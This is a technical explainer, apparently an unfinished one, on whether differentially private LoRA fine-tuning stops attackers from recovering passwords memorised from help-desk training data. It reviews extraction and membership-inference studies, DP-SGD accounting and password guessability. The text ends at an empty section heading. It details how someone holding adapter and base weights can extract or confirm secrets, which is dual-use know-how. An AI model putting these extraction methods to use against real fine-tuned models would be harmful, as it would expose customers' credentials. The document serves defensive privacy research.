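# Does Differentially Private Fine-Tuning Limit the Recovery of Passwords from LoRA-Adapted Language Models?

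## Passwords in training data, LoRA and differential privacy

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller body of text so that it does one job better. Companies often use their own records for this, such as support chats, code and email. Those records can contain secrets, and language models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text. Differentially private fine-tuning sets a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the finished model. Engineers report the strength of differential privacy (DP) as two numbers, epsilon and delta, but outsiders can find it hard to tell how much protection these numbers represent. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, finished guidelines to help organisations evaluate the claims of DP software vendors.

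Suppose a customer of an online shop writes to the help desk, "I still can't see my order. My credential is plover-7731-Kite." The message stays in the archive, and the shop later fine-tunes a public language model on that archive with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique that trains a small add-on, the adapter, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The shop then gives the adapted model to its resellers. Anyone with a copy can type "My credential is" and see whether the model continues with the customer's password.

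Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They took 200 passwords from RockYou, a well-known password wordlist, put each one into a sentence beginning "My credential is", and mixed the sentences into customer-support exchanges. They used LoRA to fine-tune OPT, a Facebook model with 1.3 billion parameters, on this data, then prompted it with the opening words of the sentence. They recovered 37 of the 200 passwords. They deliberately made leakage easy by training for 200 passes over the data to encourage overfitting, and an attacker would try at least one of the passwords ("1234567890") without a model. The experiment shows that passwords can leak this way, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary fine-tuning run leaks a strong password.

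We assume the attacker has the adapted model and the public base model, can read every weight, and can run as many prompts as the hardware allows.

### How credentials get into the data

Customers type passwords into support tickets even when the company asks them not to. In August 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, learned that an outsider had accessed its support case system, and it told customers to treat any password or token they had shared there as compromised (Cloudflare, 2025). When Cloudflare searched the stolen cases, it found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs use to log in. Developers also leave credentials in code and workplace tools. GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding leaked secrets, attributes about 28% of the incidents it sees to collaboration and productivity tools.

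*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026), a post published by the security firm Truffle Security, reports the largest count of credentials in AI training data. The firm scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found 221,303 distinct credentials that still worked, across 6,003 datasets. Some came from chat logs. For example, one person pasted a key into a ChatGPT conversation that was included in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and copies of WildChat carried the key into 1,131 datasets.

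Truffle Security sells secret scanning too, and most of what it scanned was scraped code and web text, which is very different from one company's ticket archive. But its method also misses secrets like the one in the example. The scanner counts a credential only after the provider confirms that it works, and it can't test a shop customer's password that appears in a sentence without a username or address. Nobody outside a company can scan its private archive, so the evidence for fine-tuning data itself comes from incidents like Cloudflare's.

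### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a piece of text when training on that text has made the model markedly more likely to produce it. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this by prompting a model with the first half of a secret and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. The secrets were phone numbers and similar details from Enron's email archive.

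The attack on the help-desk customer is extraction, in which the attacker does not know the password and recovers it from the model. In membership inference, the attacker already has a string and wants to find out whether it was in the training set. The appendix of *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes membership inference as a one-bit question, whereas extraction has to produce the sequence.

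Suppose the base model gives "plover-7731-Kite" a probability of one in a trillion after the words "My credential is", and fine-tuning raises that to one in a billion. An attacker who already has the string can compare the two models and see a thousandfold rise. If other strings of the same shape rose only twofold or threefold, the customer's message was very probably in the training set. The same rise barely helps an attacker who doesn't have the string. That attacker would need to sample about a billion continuations to see the password once, and would then have to pick it out from all the others.

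Experiments support this distinction. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that an attack can correctly identify a text as training data even when the model is no more likely than expected to generate it. Yet the appendix on book extraction also describes reliable membership inference on language models as extraordinarily difficult and extraction as relatively straightforward, which seems to suggest the opposite. The difference is probably in the texts each attack is judged on. Extraction successes are counted among passages the model readily reproduces, while a membership test must classify every text, including those that barely affected the model.

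Attackers also combine extraction with membership inference. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) studies a pipeline that generates a large volume of text and then uses membership inference to pick out the training data. To find a password, the attacker can instead take ten million candidates from a wordlist, score them under the base and fine-tuned models, and choose the one whose probability rose most. This works only if the true password's probability rose more than every other candidate's, which is a harder condition than passing a threshold. Testers plant made-up strings in the training data and use each string's rank among the candidates to compute a measure called exposure. Extraction is barely harder than membership inference when the list of candidates is short, but a long random password is unlikely to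 be on any list the attacker could work through.

### The adapter

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each such matrix W₀ and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The engineer chooses a small value for the rank r. The constant α scales the adapter's contribution. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model.

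*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a LoRA rank of 8 as example sizes. Full fine-tuning would adjust 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while LoRA adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. This saves a lot of memory, but the adapter is still much larger than a password. At two bytes per number, the adapter for this one matrix takes up 131,072 bytes, while the password "plover-7731-Kite" takes up 16.

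A company can merge the adapter into the base weights before shipping, so that the customer receives only W. An attacker who also has W₀ can still recover the adapter's update, (α/r) · BA, by subtracting W₀ from W. That difference contains everything the fine-tuning data contributed, but nothing the base model learned earlier from public text. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) note in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* that the base model is already public, so any privacy loss from its own training has already happened. If the customer's password had leaked onto the web years ago, training the adapter carefully would not undo that leak.

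### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that differential privacy is a definition and that many different algorithms can satisfy it. The definition compares two training sets, one with a given record and one without it, and asks how different the results can be:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the whole training procedure, including its random choices. Run it twice on the same data and it produces two different adapters.
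- D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, which means that they differ in one record. Here D contains the customer's message and D′ lacks it. The inequality must hold for every such pair, and also with D and D′ swapped.
- S is any set of outcomes. It could be the set of all adapters that complete "My credential is" with the customer's password. Pr is the probability over the random choices in M.
- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 they are equal, and the training ignores its data altogether. At ε = 1 an outcome can become 2.7 times as probable because of the record, at ε = 3 about 20 times, and at ε = 8 about 2,981 times.
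- δ (delta) is an extra allowance on top of the ratio.

A small ε does not protect every record if δ is too large. A procedure that simply publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 100,000 records and δ = 1/100,000, it would publish one person's record on average. For this reason, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a δ below one divided by the number of records, and the textbook chapter *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) recommends going far below that.

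The company chooses what counts as a record. Hu, Wu and their co-authors use one training sample, while Yu and colleagues use everything that comes from one user, which gives a stronger guarantee at the same epsilon. If the customer sent the password in two messages and each message is a record, removing one leaves the other in D′, and only the weaker guarantee of group privacy covers the pair. Definitions of neighbouring datasets also differ. Fioretto and colleagues distinguish adding or removing a record from replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an epsilon computed under one definition does not carry over unchanged to the other.

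The definition also deliberately permits some harms. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurer raises his premiums after a medical study links smoking to cancer. They do not count this as a leak, since the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. Similarly, if the shop's staff hand out temporary passwords that all consist of a bird, four digits and a toy, the model will learn that pattern from hundreds of other messages. The attacker can then guess this customer's password more easily, and differential privacy permits this because it would happen whether or not the customer's own message was in the data.

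The guarantee covers both the adapter's weights and anything an attacker does with them, a property called post-processing. Let g be any such use of the adapter, for example merging it, running a million prompts, or ranking a wordlist and choosing the top entry. If g involves no randomness, its result falls in a set S exactly when the adapter falls in the set of adapters that g maps into S. That second set is itself a set of outcomes of M, so the inequality already covers it, with the same epsilon and delta. A randomised attack is a random choice among such fixed attacks, and averaging over them preserves the inequality. The argument makes no assumption about the attacker's computing power or other knowledge, so it also applies to future attacks.

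This holds only if g does not access the training data again. If the company connects the adapted model to a search tool over the same ticket archive, the tool can fetch the customer's message directly, and the epsilon from training does not limit that disclosure. Training a second adapter on the same tickets uses more of the privacy budget, and the company has to account for both adapters together.

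### Training with DP-SGD

Ordinary training is not differentially private because it does not limit how much a single record can affect the model. The standard remedy is Abadi and colleagues' version of differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Yu and colleagues apply it only to the adapter and keep the base weights frozen. In an example run of 2,000 steps, with a sampling rate of 1/100, a noise multiplier of 1 and a delta of one in a million, each step goes as follows.

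1. **Sample.** Pick each record independently with probability q, the sampling rate. At q = 1/100, the 2,000 steps use the customer's message about 20 times in all.
2. **Compute a gradient for each record.** The gradient g is a list of numbers, one for each trainable weight in A and B, that gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the model's prediction error for this record.
3. **Clip.** Divide g by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length and C is a fixed clipping norm. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
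4. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients and add to every coordinate a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier. Divide the result by the expected number of records in the sample.
5. **Update.** Move the weights a small distance against this noisy average.
6. **Account.** Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, from which the accountant computes epsilon for the chosen delta at the end.

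Many engineers also clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but they can do so after averaging. Privacy requires clipping each record's gradient before averaging. Otherwise, one record with a very large gradient could dominate the average, and shrinking the average afterwards would not change its direction.

With C = 1 and σ = 1, the customer's message can shift the sum by up to one standard deviation of the noise in a step that includes it. The message contributes a vector of length 1 at most, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along any single direction. The whole noise vector is much longer, about 256 for the 65,536 adapter weights of the single matrix above (the square root of 65,536), but an attacker who can work out which way the message would push the weights can ignore the noise in every other direction. Much of the protection comes from the sampling, since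 99 steps in 100 leave the message out and the attacker does not know which. The accounting somewhat overstates the risk from the attacker assumed here, because it allows for someone who watches the noisy result of every step, while this attacker sees only the final weights.

The epsilon from that calculation is an upper limit, and a better proof can lower it without any change to the training. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps with a sampling rate of 1/100, a noise multiplier of 4 and a delta of 1/100,000. The best general theorem available at the time gave an epsilon of 9.34. Their own accountant, which tracks the particular shape of the noise, gave 1.26 for the same training. This lowered the proven limit on the ratio, e^ε, from about 11,400 to about 3.5.

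### The recovery probability

A reported epsilon therefore does not translate directly into an amount of leakage. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on profiles of fictitious authors, always at ε = 8, and varied only the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate. Some of the models named the genre of more than 80% of the authors, while others learned very little. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, because it allows a ratio of 2,981, a genre is easy to guess, and the researchers had added paraphrases of the profiles, so the same fact appeared in several records. A password might be much harder to guess than a genre and occur only once, but it might also be as easy to guess as "1234567890" and appear in forty tickets.

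The recovery probability, p₁, is the chance that the attacker names the customer's password when the message was in the training set. The baseline guess probability, p₀, is the same attacker's chance when the company trained on everything except that message. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness in the training and in the attack. How large can p₁ be, given epsilon, delta and the data?

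## What LoRA does to memorisation without differential privacy

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning adds no noise and gives no epsilon, so any protection for the customer's password has to come from the adapter itself, which has far fewer parameters to train than the full model. In most experiments, models trained with LoRA reproduce less of their training text than fully fine-tuned models. But the size of the reduction depends on the rank, the number of copies of the text and how the engineers arrange it, and in one experiment a LoRA-adapted model learned random ten-digit numbers almost perfectly.

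### The RockYou passwords

Marinelli and Eckhoff recovered 37 of 200 passwords from an OPT model adapted without differential privacy. They placed each password on its own line after a customer's request and the staff's reply. They set α to 64 but do not report the rank, r, so the adapter's multiplier, α/r, could have been 8 (at rank 8) or 1 (at rank 64).

They argue that overfitting the model with 200 epochs (passes over the data) makes the test better reflect the risks of real deployment. This is hard to accept because a help desk has no reason to train for so long.

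The choice of passwords is a bigger problem. They are the first 200 entries in RockYou, which lists passwords in order of popularity, so they are among the most common in the world. An attacker could get all 200 by copying the top of the list, compared with the 37 recovered from the model. Many of them were probably also in the base model's original training text. Marinelli and Eckhoff do not report how many of the 200 the unadapted model produces after the same prompt, so we cannot tell how many of the 37 came from the fine-tuning. They compared the passwords by length, number of digits and character frequency, and found that the model produced simpler ones more often. This may be because the base model could already produce some of them, or because simple strings are easier to learn.

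The figure of 37 out of 200, or 18.5%, is not an estimate of p₁, the probability of recovering a particular customer's password, either. All 200 passwords follow the words "My credential is", and a model that always gives its most probable continuation would complete that prompt with the same password every time. To get 37 different passwords, the researchers must have varied the prompt or sampled repeatedly, and the paper does not give the number of attempts. The output also doesn't identify which customer each password belongs to.

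### Editing the passwords out

Marinelli and Eckhoff then tried to remove the passwords from the trained model with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters one weight matrix to change what a model has stored about a subject. To choose the matrix, they fed the model the original passwords and corrupted versions, for example with a zero in place of the letter O, and looked for the layer whose response differed most between the two. They chose a matrix in the 22nd layer and added to it the product of two vectors, averaged over all the password sentences and multiplied by a scaling factor.

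With a scaling factor of 0.1, the number of recovered passwords fell from 37 to 0, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 10%, compared with 40% at the start. With a factor of 0.01, accuracy was 32%, but 5 passwords were still recovered. The accuracy figures are rough because they come from only a handful of samples. The 40% also appears to describe OPT before any fine-tuning, so the 200 epochs of fine-tuning may have caused part of the drop in accuracy. The stronger edit probably caused most of it, since the same fine-tuned model still had 32% accuracy after the weaker edit.

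A model this damaged may fail to produce a password because it fails at most things. Further training on WikiText brought accuracy back up to 19%, but the paper reports no second password test afterwards.

The edit is also weak against an attacker who holds the weights. It changes a single matrix, which the attacker can replace with the original from the public base model while keeping the adapter's changes in every other layer. Marinelli and Eckhoff did not test whether this makes the passwords recoverable again.

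### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Wang and Li (2025) report the most reassuring results in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on scientific papers for ten epochs, drew 1,000 samples from each model, and ran a plagiarism detector on them. When they repeated each paper 20 times in the data, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of the samples from a fully fine-tuned model, but in almost none from a model tuned with LoRA at rank 16. A looser test, which compared the samples with the training text by meaning, also showed little copying under LoRA.

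Neither test provides much evidence about password recovery. Wang and Li started each sample from an empty prompt, while the help-desk attacker types "My credential is". If a model had memorised 100,000 messages perfectly and reproduced them at random, a thousand samples would include the customer's message only about 1% of the time. The meaning-based test is poor at distinguishing a sentence with the right password from the same sentence with a wrong one, because the two mean almost the same thing. Wang and Li leave open whether stronger extraction attacks would recover more.

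In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) used a targeted attack to measure memorisation. They mixed medical records into a set of medical questions and answers, and repeated 30% of the records ten times. After training, they gave the model the beginning of a record and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. In federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data, LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy. It also reduced memorisation in ordinary centralised training. The benefit was smaller for Mistral 7B than for Llama 2 7B.

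This experiment has the control that the RockYou experiment lacks. Before fine-tuning, the models in the federated test completed fewer than 0.06% of the sequences, so almost all the later matches came from the fine-tuning data. Bossy and colleagues also varied the rank for one model, Llama 3.2 3B, in centralised training:

| LoRA rank | Exact matches, records included once | Exact matches, records included ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
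|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.31% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21.05% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.42% | 37.35% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 48.95% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.63% | 49.81% | 53.0% |

Between rank 16 and rank 128, accuracy hardly changes, but exact matches among the repeated records rise from 0.31% to 37%, which an engineer watching only accuracy would not notice. At rank 64, a record with ten copies is about 68 times as likely to come out word for word as a record with one. The table doesn't fully isolate the effect of rank, because the researchers also raised α and lowered the learning rate as rank increased.

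The low figures for single records are encouraging, but a 50-token match is a demanding test, and a password has only a few tokens. A model that got each token right 90% of the time, independently, would complete 50 tokens about 0.5% of the time and eight tokens about 43% of the time. However, the characters of a random password are usually harder to predict than the words of a medical record. The choice of test also affects the results for medical records. At rank 16, 0.31% of the repeated records matched exactly, but 6.2% passed a looser test of word overlap.

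When Bossy and colleagues tracked a model during training, memorisation kept growing after accuracy had levelled off, so stopping early removes some of the risk without reducing accuracy. They also found that clipping gradients without adding noise reduced memorisation and improved accuracy, though clipping alone provides no privacy guarantee.

### Random numbers

The strongest evidence against relying on LoRA comes from Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*. To test a defence that smooths a model's output probabilities, they built Names2IDs, a dataset that pairs made-up names with ten-digit numbers. They trained Llama 2 7B on 3,000 pairs without the defence, using LoRA at rank 64 for 20 epochs. They then gave the model a name and had it generate the number one token at a time.

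On average, the attack extracted 9.79 of each number's ten digits. Every incomplete number is missing at least one digit, so the attack must have extracted at least 79% of the numbers in full.

Guessing cannot explain this recovery. The chance of guessing a random ten-digit number is one in ten billion, about the same as for a password of five random keyboard characters. When Segal and colleagues asked a fully fine-tuned model about names outside its training data, it got an average of 0.12 digits right, compared with 0.11 for blind guessing. For names in the training data, the recovery probability with LoRA was almost eight billion times the probability of guessing. A differential privacy guarantee with ε = 8 and a tiny δ would limit this factor to about 2,981.

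The model saw each pair 20 times, once per epoch, which is about as often as the example run uses the customer's message.

Fully fine-tuned models leaked less in the same test, 7.4 digits on average, but the comparison is not fair because the training data was arranged differently. For full fine-tuning, Segal and colleagues joined many pairs into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. When they did the same with LoRA, the model memorised too little for them to evaluate their defence, so they gave each pair its own short sequence. Engineers often join short texts to save computing time. If they later stop for reasons unrelated to privacy, that change alone could turn a low measured leak into a nearly complete one.

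Names2IDs is easy to attack because every line has the same format, the name directly before each number identifies it, and the data contain almost nothing else to learn. A password in a large and varied ticket archive would probably be harder to extract, so the 79% is not an estimate for the help desk. But it shows that low rank alone does not prevent a model from storing random secrets.

### What the base model already produces

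Another result seems to contradict the table of ranks. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on German hospital discharge summaries with a memory-saving form of LoRA. They gave the model the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter, and sampled 32 continuations. They extracted 849 names in total at both rank 8 and rank 64, although the number of distinct names rose from 165 to 199.

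Rank may still make a difference. In the same test, the base model produced 815 names, 205 of them distinct, before it had seen any of the summaries. Many names are easy to guess from the context and a first letter, so most of the 849 were probably guesses. When the researchers took only the most probable continuation, the base model produced 25 names and the fine-tuned models averaged 46 over five runs. Fine-tuning therefore increased the average, but the results varied widely from run to run.

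The names in this study also appeared only in the model's input, not in the text it was trained to produce. Some names in document headers were among the most frequent in the data, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. A customer's password is in a similar position if a help desk trains its model to produce only the staff's replies and none of those replies repeats the password. In the RockYou experiment, however, the passwords were part of the text the model was trained to produce.

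These differences explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The customer's password resembles a Names2IDs number because it is short, rare and follows a predictable phrase, which suggests a recovery rate above 79%. It also resembles a medical record that appears only once, because it sits in a large body of other text, which suggests a rate below 1%. In none of these experiments is a random secret hidden in a varied archive while only the rank changes. A study of Google's Gemma 3 models, discussed below with the tests that use planted passwords, examines rank and randomness more directly.

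### The claim that LoRA is private by design

Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024) argue in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* that one version of LoRA is differentially private without added noise. In that version, the engineer draws the matrix A at random, freezes it, and trains only B. If their argument holds, nobody would need experiments to settle these questions for that version.

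Let G be the sum of the gradients over all training steps, as full fine-tuning would compute them for the weight matrix, and let η be the learning rate. Setting the scale α/r to 1, the finished weights are:

W = W₀ − ηG·AᵀA

Without the factor AᵀA, this would be an ordinary full update. Because A is random, AᵀA is also random. With the usual scaling, it equals the identity matrix on average, but any single draw differs from the identity, and the difference grows as the rank falls. LoRA therefore acts like full fine-tuning with random errors in the gradients. DP-SGD also adds random errors to the gradients. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi derive a privacy guarantee from random sketching, which compresses data by multiplying them by a random matrix.

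The guarantee comes with conditions. A must stay frozen, the company must release only the final weights, and no record's gradient may be longer than a constant C. In addition, the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ must stay above some positive number λ, and the following quantity must be greater than 1:

Γ = ηβbλ / (4C²T((1 + ηβ)^T − 1))

Here b is the batch size, T is the number of steps and β measures how quickly the gradients can change. The formula looks as if a company could satisfy it by choosing a suitable learning rate, but a short calculation rules that out:

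- Each step's average gradient has length at most C, so G has length at most TC.
- If the weight matrix has n rows, GGᵀ has n eigenvalues, and they add up to at most T²C². The smallest is therefore at most T²C²/n, and λ cannot be larger than that.
- (1 + ηβ)^T − 1 is at least Tηβ.

Putting these into the formula gives Γ ≤ b/(4n). The theorem therefore provides an epsilon only if the batch contains more than four records for every row of the matrix, which ordinary batches do not. The GPT-2 matrices in the paper's experiments have 768 rows and would require a batch of more than 3,072 records, but Malekmohammadi and Farnadi used batches of 8 and 16. A matrix with 4,096 rows would require more than 16,384 records.

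There is also a more basic objection. Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, prove that an update of this form, without added noise, is not differentially private for any epsilon and any delta below 1. They trace the problem to the symmetry of AᵀA, and a run with a single training step shows how an attacker could use it. The update is then U = −ηG·AᵀA. Differential privacy has to hold even against someone who knows every other record and wants to test whether one particular message was in the data. That attacker can compute G twice, once with the message and once without it, and multiply U by the transpose of each version. The correct version gives

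UGᵀ = −η(GAᵀ)(GAᵀ)ᵀ,

which is a symmetric matrix. The wrong version almost never does. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart without ever seeing A.

This also shows where the earlier proof has a gap. The sketching argument holds for GAᵀ while A remains secret, but the company releases GAᵀA. Post-processing does not cover the multiplication by A, because A is the random matrix that was supposed to hide G. If the company ships A and B as separate files, the attacker can read A directly.

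Ordinary LoRA also trains A, but its first step is identical to that of the version with A frozen. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A, BᵀG, is also zero and A does not change. Hu and colleagues conclude that standard LoRA cannot be differentially private without added noise.

They confirmed this with a membership inference attack on image classifiers trained with LoRA. The attacker chose the planted record and knew all the other training records. They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the training set above a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.99 at every rank from 16 to 512.

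Weaker attackers do less well. On Enron emails, Malekmohammadi and Farnadi measured an AUC of 0.876 for full fine-tuning, 0.757 for LoRA and 0.614 for LoRA with A frozen. Part of this drop may be because the LoRA models learned less, since they also predicted new emails less well. On Penn Treebank, another text collection, LoRA gave almost no protection, with an AUC of 0.961 compared with 0.963 for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues see no conflict between such results and their own, because an attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows. They also prove that LoRA's randomness can strengthen a privacy guarantee once training adds noise, but it cannot replace the noise.

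### What a low measured leak guarantees

A measured leak is the success rate of one attack on one trained model, and a better attack can raise it even if the model stays the same. Jun and No (2026) show this in *JUMP* with LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 scientific papers and tried to tell those papers from others. An attack that used only the fine-tuned model's prediction error had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. An attack that compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, on words the base model found hard to predict, reached 0.94. A company that ran only the first attack would have concluded that its model leaked almost nothing, but the help-desk attacker has the base model and can run the second attack.

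A high measured leakage rate is therefore more informative than a low one. If an attack recovers 79% of a set of secrets, the best attack on that model recovers at least as many, but if it recovers none, the company knows only that this attack failed on this adapter and these strings. Measured leakage can still help the company choose between training settings. In the table of ranks, for example, rank 128 memorises far more than rank 16 and is no more accurate, which is a good reason to prefer rank 16.

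But the shop cannot use a low result to bound the chance that a reseller recovers "plover-7731-Kite". To do that, it has to add noise during training and estimate p₀, the chance that the attacker would have guessed the password anyway, because differential privacy limits the recovery probability only relative to p₀.

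## How guessable the password is before training

An attacker who has never seen the customer's message might still guess the password, with help from lists of leaked passwords and whatever the adapter learned from other messages. All of this counts towards p₀.

An attacker who always guesses "123456" has a success probability of 1 against a customer who chose that password and 0 against anyone else. Neither figure helps a shop that doesn't know which password the attacker will guess. From here on, p₀ is therefore also an average over the passwords the customer might have chosen, weighted by probability. The limit from differential privacy holds for each possible password, so it holds for the average too. An attacker with one guess does best to name the most likely password, and p₀ is then that password's probability.

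### Secrecy in bits

Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, convert such a probability into bits of secrecy:

b = log₂(1/p₀)

Each additional bit halves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. The number of bits depends on what the attacker already knows as well as on the secret. A random ten-digit phone number has 33.2 bits, but only 23.3 for an attacker who knows the three-digit area code and has seven digits left to guess.

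The same formula gives the secrecy that remains after training if p₁ replaces p₀. Stock and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 without differential privacy on text that included an invented credit card number of 16 random digits. The number had 53 bits of secrecy before training and 0.6 bits afterwards, when the model completed it with a probability of 67%.

### Rare in the data and rare among people

The shop can count how many copies of a password in the ticket archive the training will use, but this count doesn't measure how hard the password is to guess. "123456" might occur in only one message, yet it would be one of the first passwords an attacker tried, because it was the most common in the RockYou leak, with about 0.9% of accounts. If an engineer pastes a random access key into forty tickets, the key is common in the data, although nobody could guess it.

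Counts of real passwords are the best guide to what people choose. In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau (2012) counted the passwords of 69.3 million Yahoo users who logged in during 48 hours in May 2011. Yahoo's collection procedure scrambled each password with a secret key and then destroyed the key, so Bonneau could count repeats without reading any passwords. The most common password belonged to 1.08% of users, which corresponds to a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. The ten most common covered about 1.8% of users.

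In the sample, 42.5% of users had a password that nobody else had. The counts are little help in judging how strong these passwords were, because a password that one person in a hundred million would choose and a random 128-bit string would both appear once.

Bonneau also compared groups of users by age, language, account history and other characteristics. In every group, the most common password was worth between 5.0 and 9.1 bits. Users who had stored a payment card chose the weakest passwords less often, but they did no better against an attacker with many guesses. A shop therefore can't assume that customers with stored payment details chose strong passwords. These data are old, and password managers and stricter rules may have led to stronger passwords since.

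Many strength meters estimate a password's strength from its length and character types. By that method, "plover-7731-Kite" has about 105 bits of entropy, because it has 16 characters and each could be any of about 94 on a keyboard. This estimate is correct only if software picked every character at random.

A password that looks random may still be easy to guess. In *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times and got the same 16-character string 18 times. An estimate based on character count gives that string 98 bits. Irregular estimated 27 bits from how often each character appeared in each position, but even that greatly overstates the difficulty of the first guess. If an attacker knows that the customer got the password this way, guessing the most common string succeeds about 36% of the time, which corresponds to 1.5 bits.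 The 27-bit estimate is an entropy, an average over all the passwords the model might produce, and Bonneau explains that entropy can be high even when a few guesses would often succeed.

### Three example passwords

The calculations in later sections use three passwords:

1. A common password with p₀ = 1/200, or 7.6 bits. At Yahoo, no more than two passwords were this popular. An attacker who knew Marinelli and Eckhoff's list of 200 passwords and picked one at random would have the same chance.
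2. "plover-7731-Kite", a human-chosen password worth 20 bits. Suppose the attacker has learned from other tickets that the shop's staff suggest passwords made of a bird, four digits and a toy, and that they use only ten birds and ten toys. That leaves 10 × 10,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 combinations, or 19.9 bits if all are equally likely. The examples round this to 20 bits, so p₀ = 1/1,048,576.
3. A random password worth 40 bits. Software picks eight characters independently from a set of 32, which gives 32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ combinations and a p₀ of about one in 1.1 trillion.

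Bonneau's Yahoo data also give a figure of about 20 bits, but it describes an attacker with unlimited guesses who wants to break into half of all accounts. That attack is roughly as hard as it would be if the passwords were random 20-bit strings. For a single guess at the password of a customer the attacker knows nothing about, p₀ is still about 1%. The shop can use 20 bits for a single guess only if it has reason to believe the password isn't popular.

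### What the attacker already knows

Knowing a password's format can help an attacker far more than knowing the customer's language. The password "plover-7731-Kite" scores 105 bits on a strength meter but has only 20 bits of uncertainty for an attacker who knows its format. In Bonneau's simulated attacks with 1,000 guesses, a guess list tailored to one language succeeded at most 2.2 times as often as a global list, a gain of about one bit.

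The attacker can also learn the format from the adapter. Stock and colleagues give the example of a model that, after being trained on "dog drinks water", assigns a higher probability to "cat drinks milk". Similarly, training on other tickets that contain the bird-digits-toy pattern raises p₀.

When only one message counts as the record, the same customer's other messages also remain in the training set. If the customer wrote elsewhere, "I use the bird from my profile picture," an attacker who finds that sentence has fewer passwords to try. Public profiles can also narrow the search. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) reports that most of the language models it tested assessed passwords better when given more personal information about the user, and warns that attackers could use such information to guess passwords.

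Old leaked passwords are often even more useful, because many people make only a small, predictable change when a site forces them to choose a new password. Suppose an old leak contains the customer's earlier password, "plover-2048-Kite". If half of such customers replace only the four digits, choosing new ones at random, each password of the form "plover-####-Kite" has a probability of 1/2 × 1/10,000 = 1/20,000. That is 14.3 bits, compared with 20 bits for an attacker who knows only the general format.

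For a known password, the shop can feed the base model "My credential is" followed by the password and multiply the probabilities the model gives to each of the password's tokens in turn. This gives the chance that one sampled continuation would contain the password, without sampling. In the earlier example, this chance was one in a trillion, or about 40 bits, but an attacker who knows the format is about a million times more likely to guess it. The model's figure therefore applies only to an attacker who samples from the model with that prompt. The shop should use the highest p₀ that any plausible attacker could reach.

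It isn't clear how much a language model learns about passwords from general text. *PassGPT+* (2026) reports that a password-guessing model built on a pretrained language model clearly outperformed one trained on passwords from scratch, which suggests that ordinary text contains useful patterns. But *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) reports that three small open models guessed poorly when simply prompted with contextual information. These results are compatible because the PassGPT+ model was also trained on leaked passwords. Poor guesses from a small model with a simple prompt are weak evidence that p₀ is low, since an attacker can fine-tune a better guesser or use a wordlist.

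### How many guesses the attacker gets

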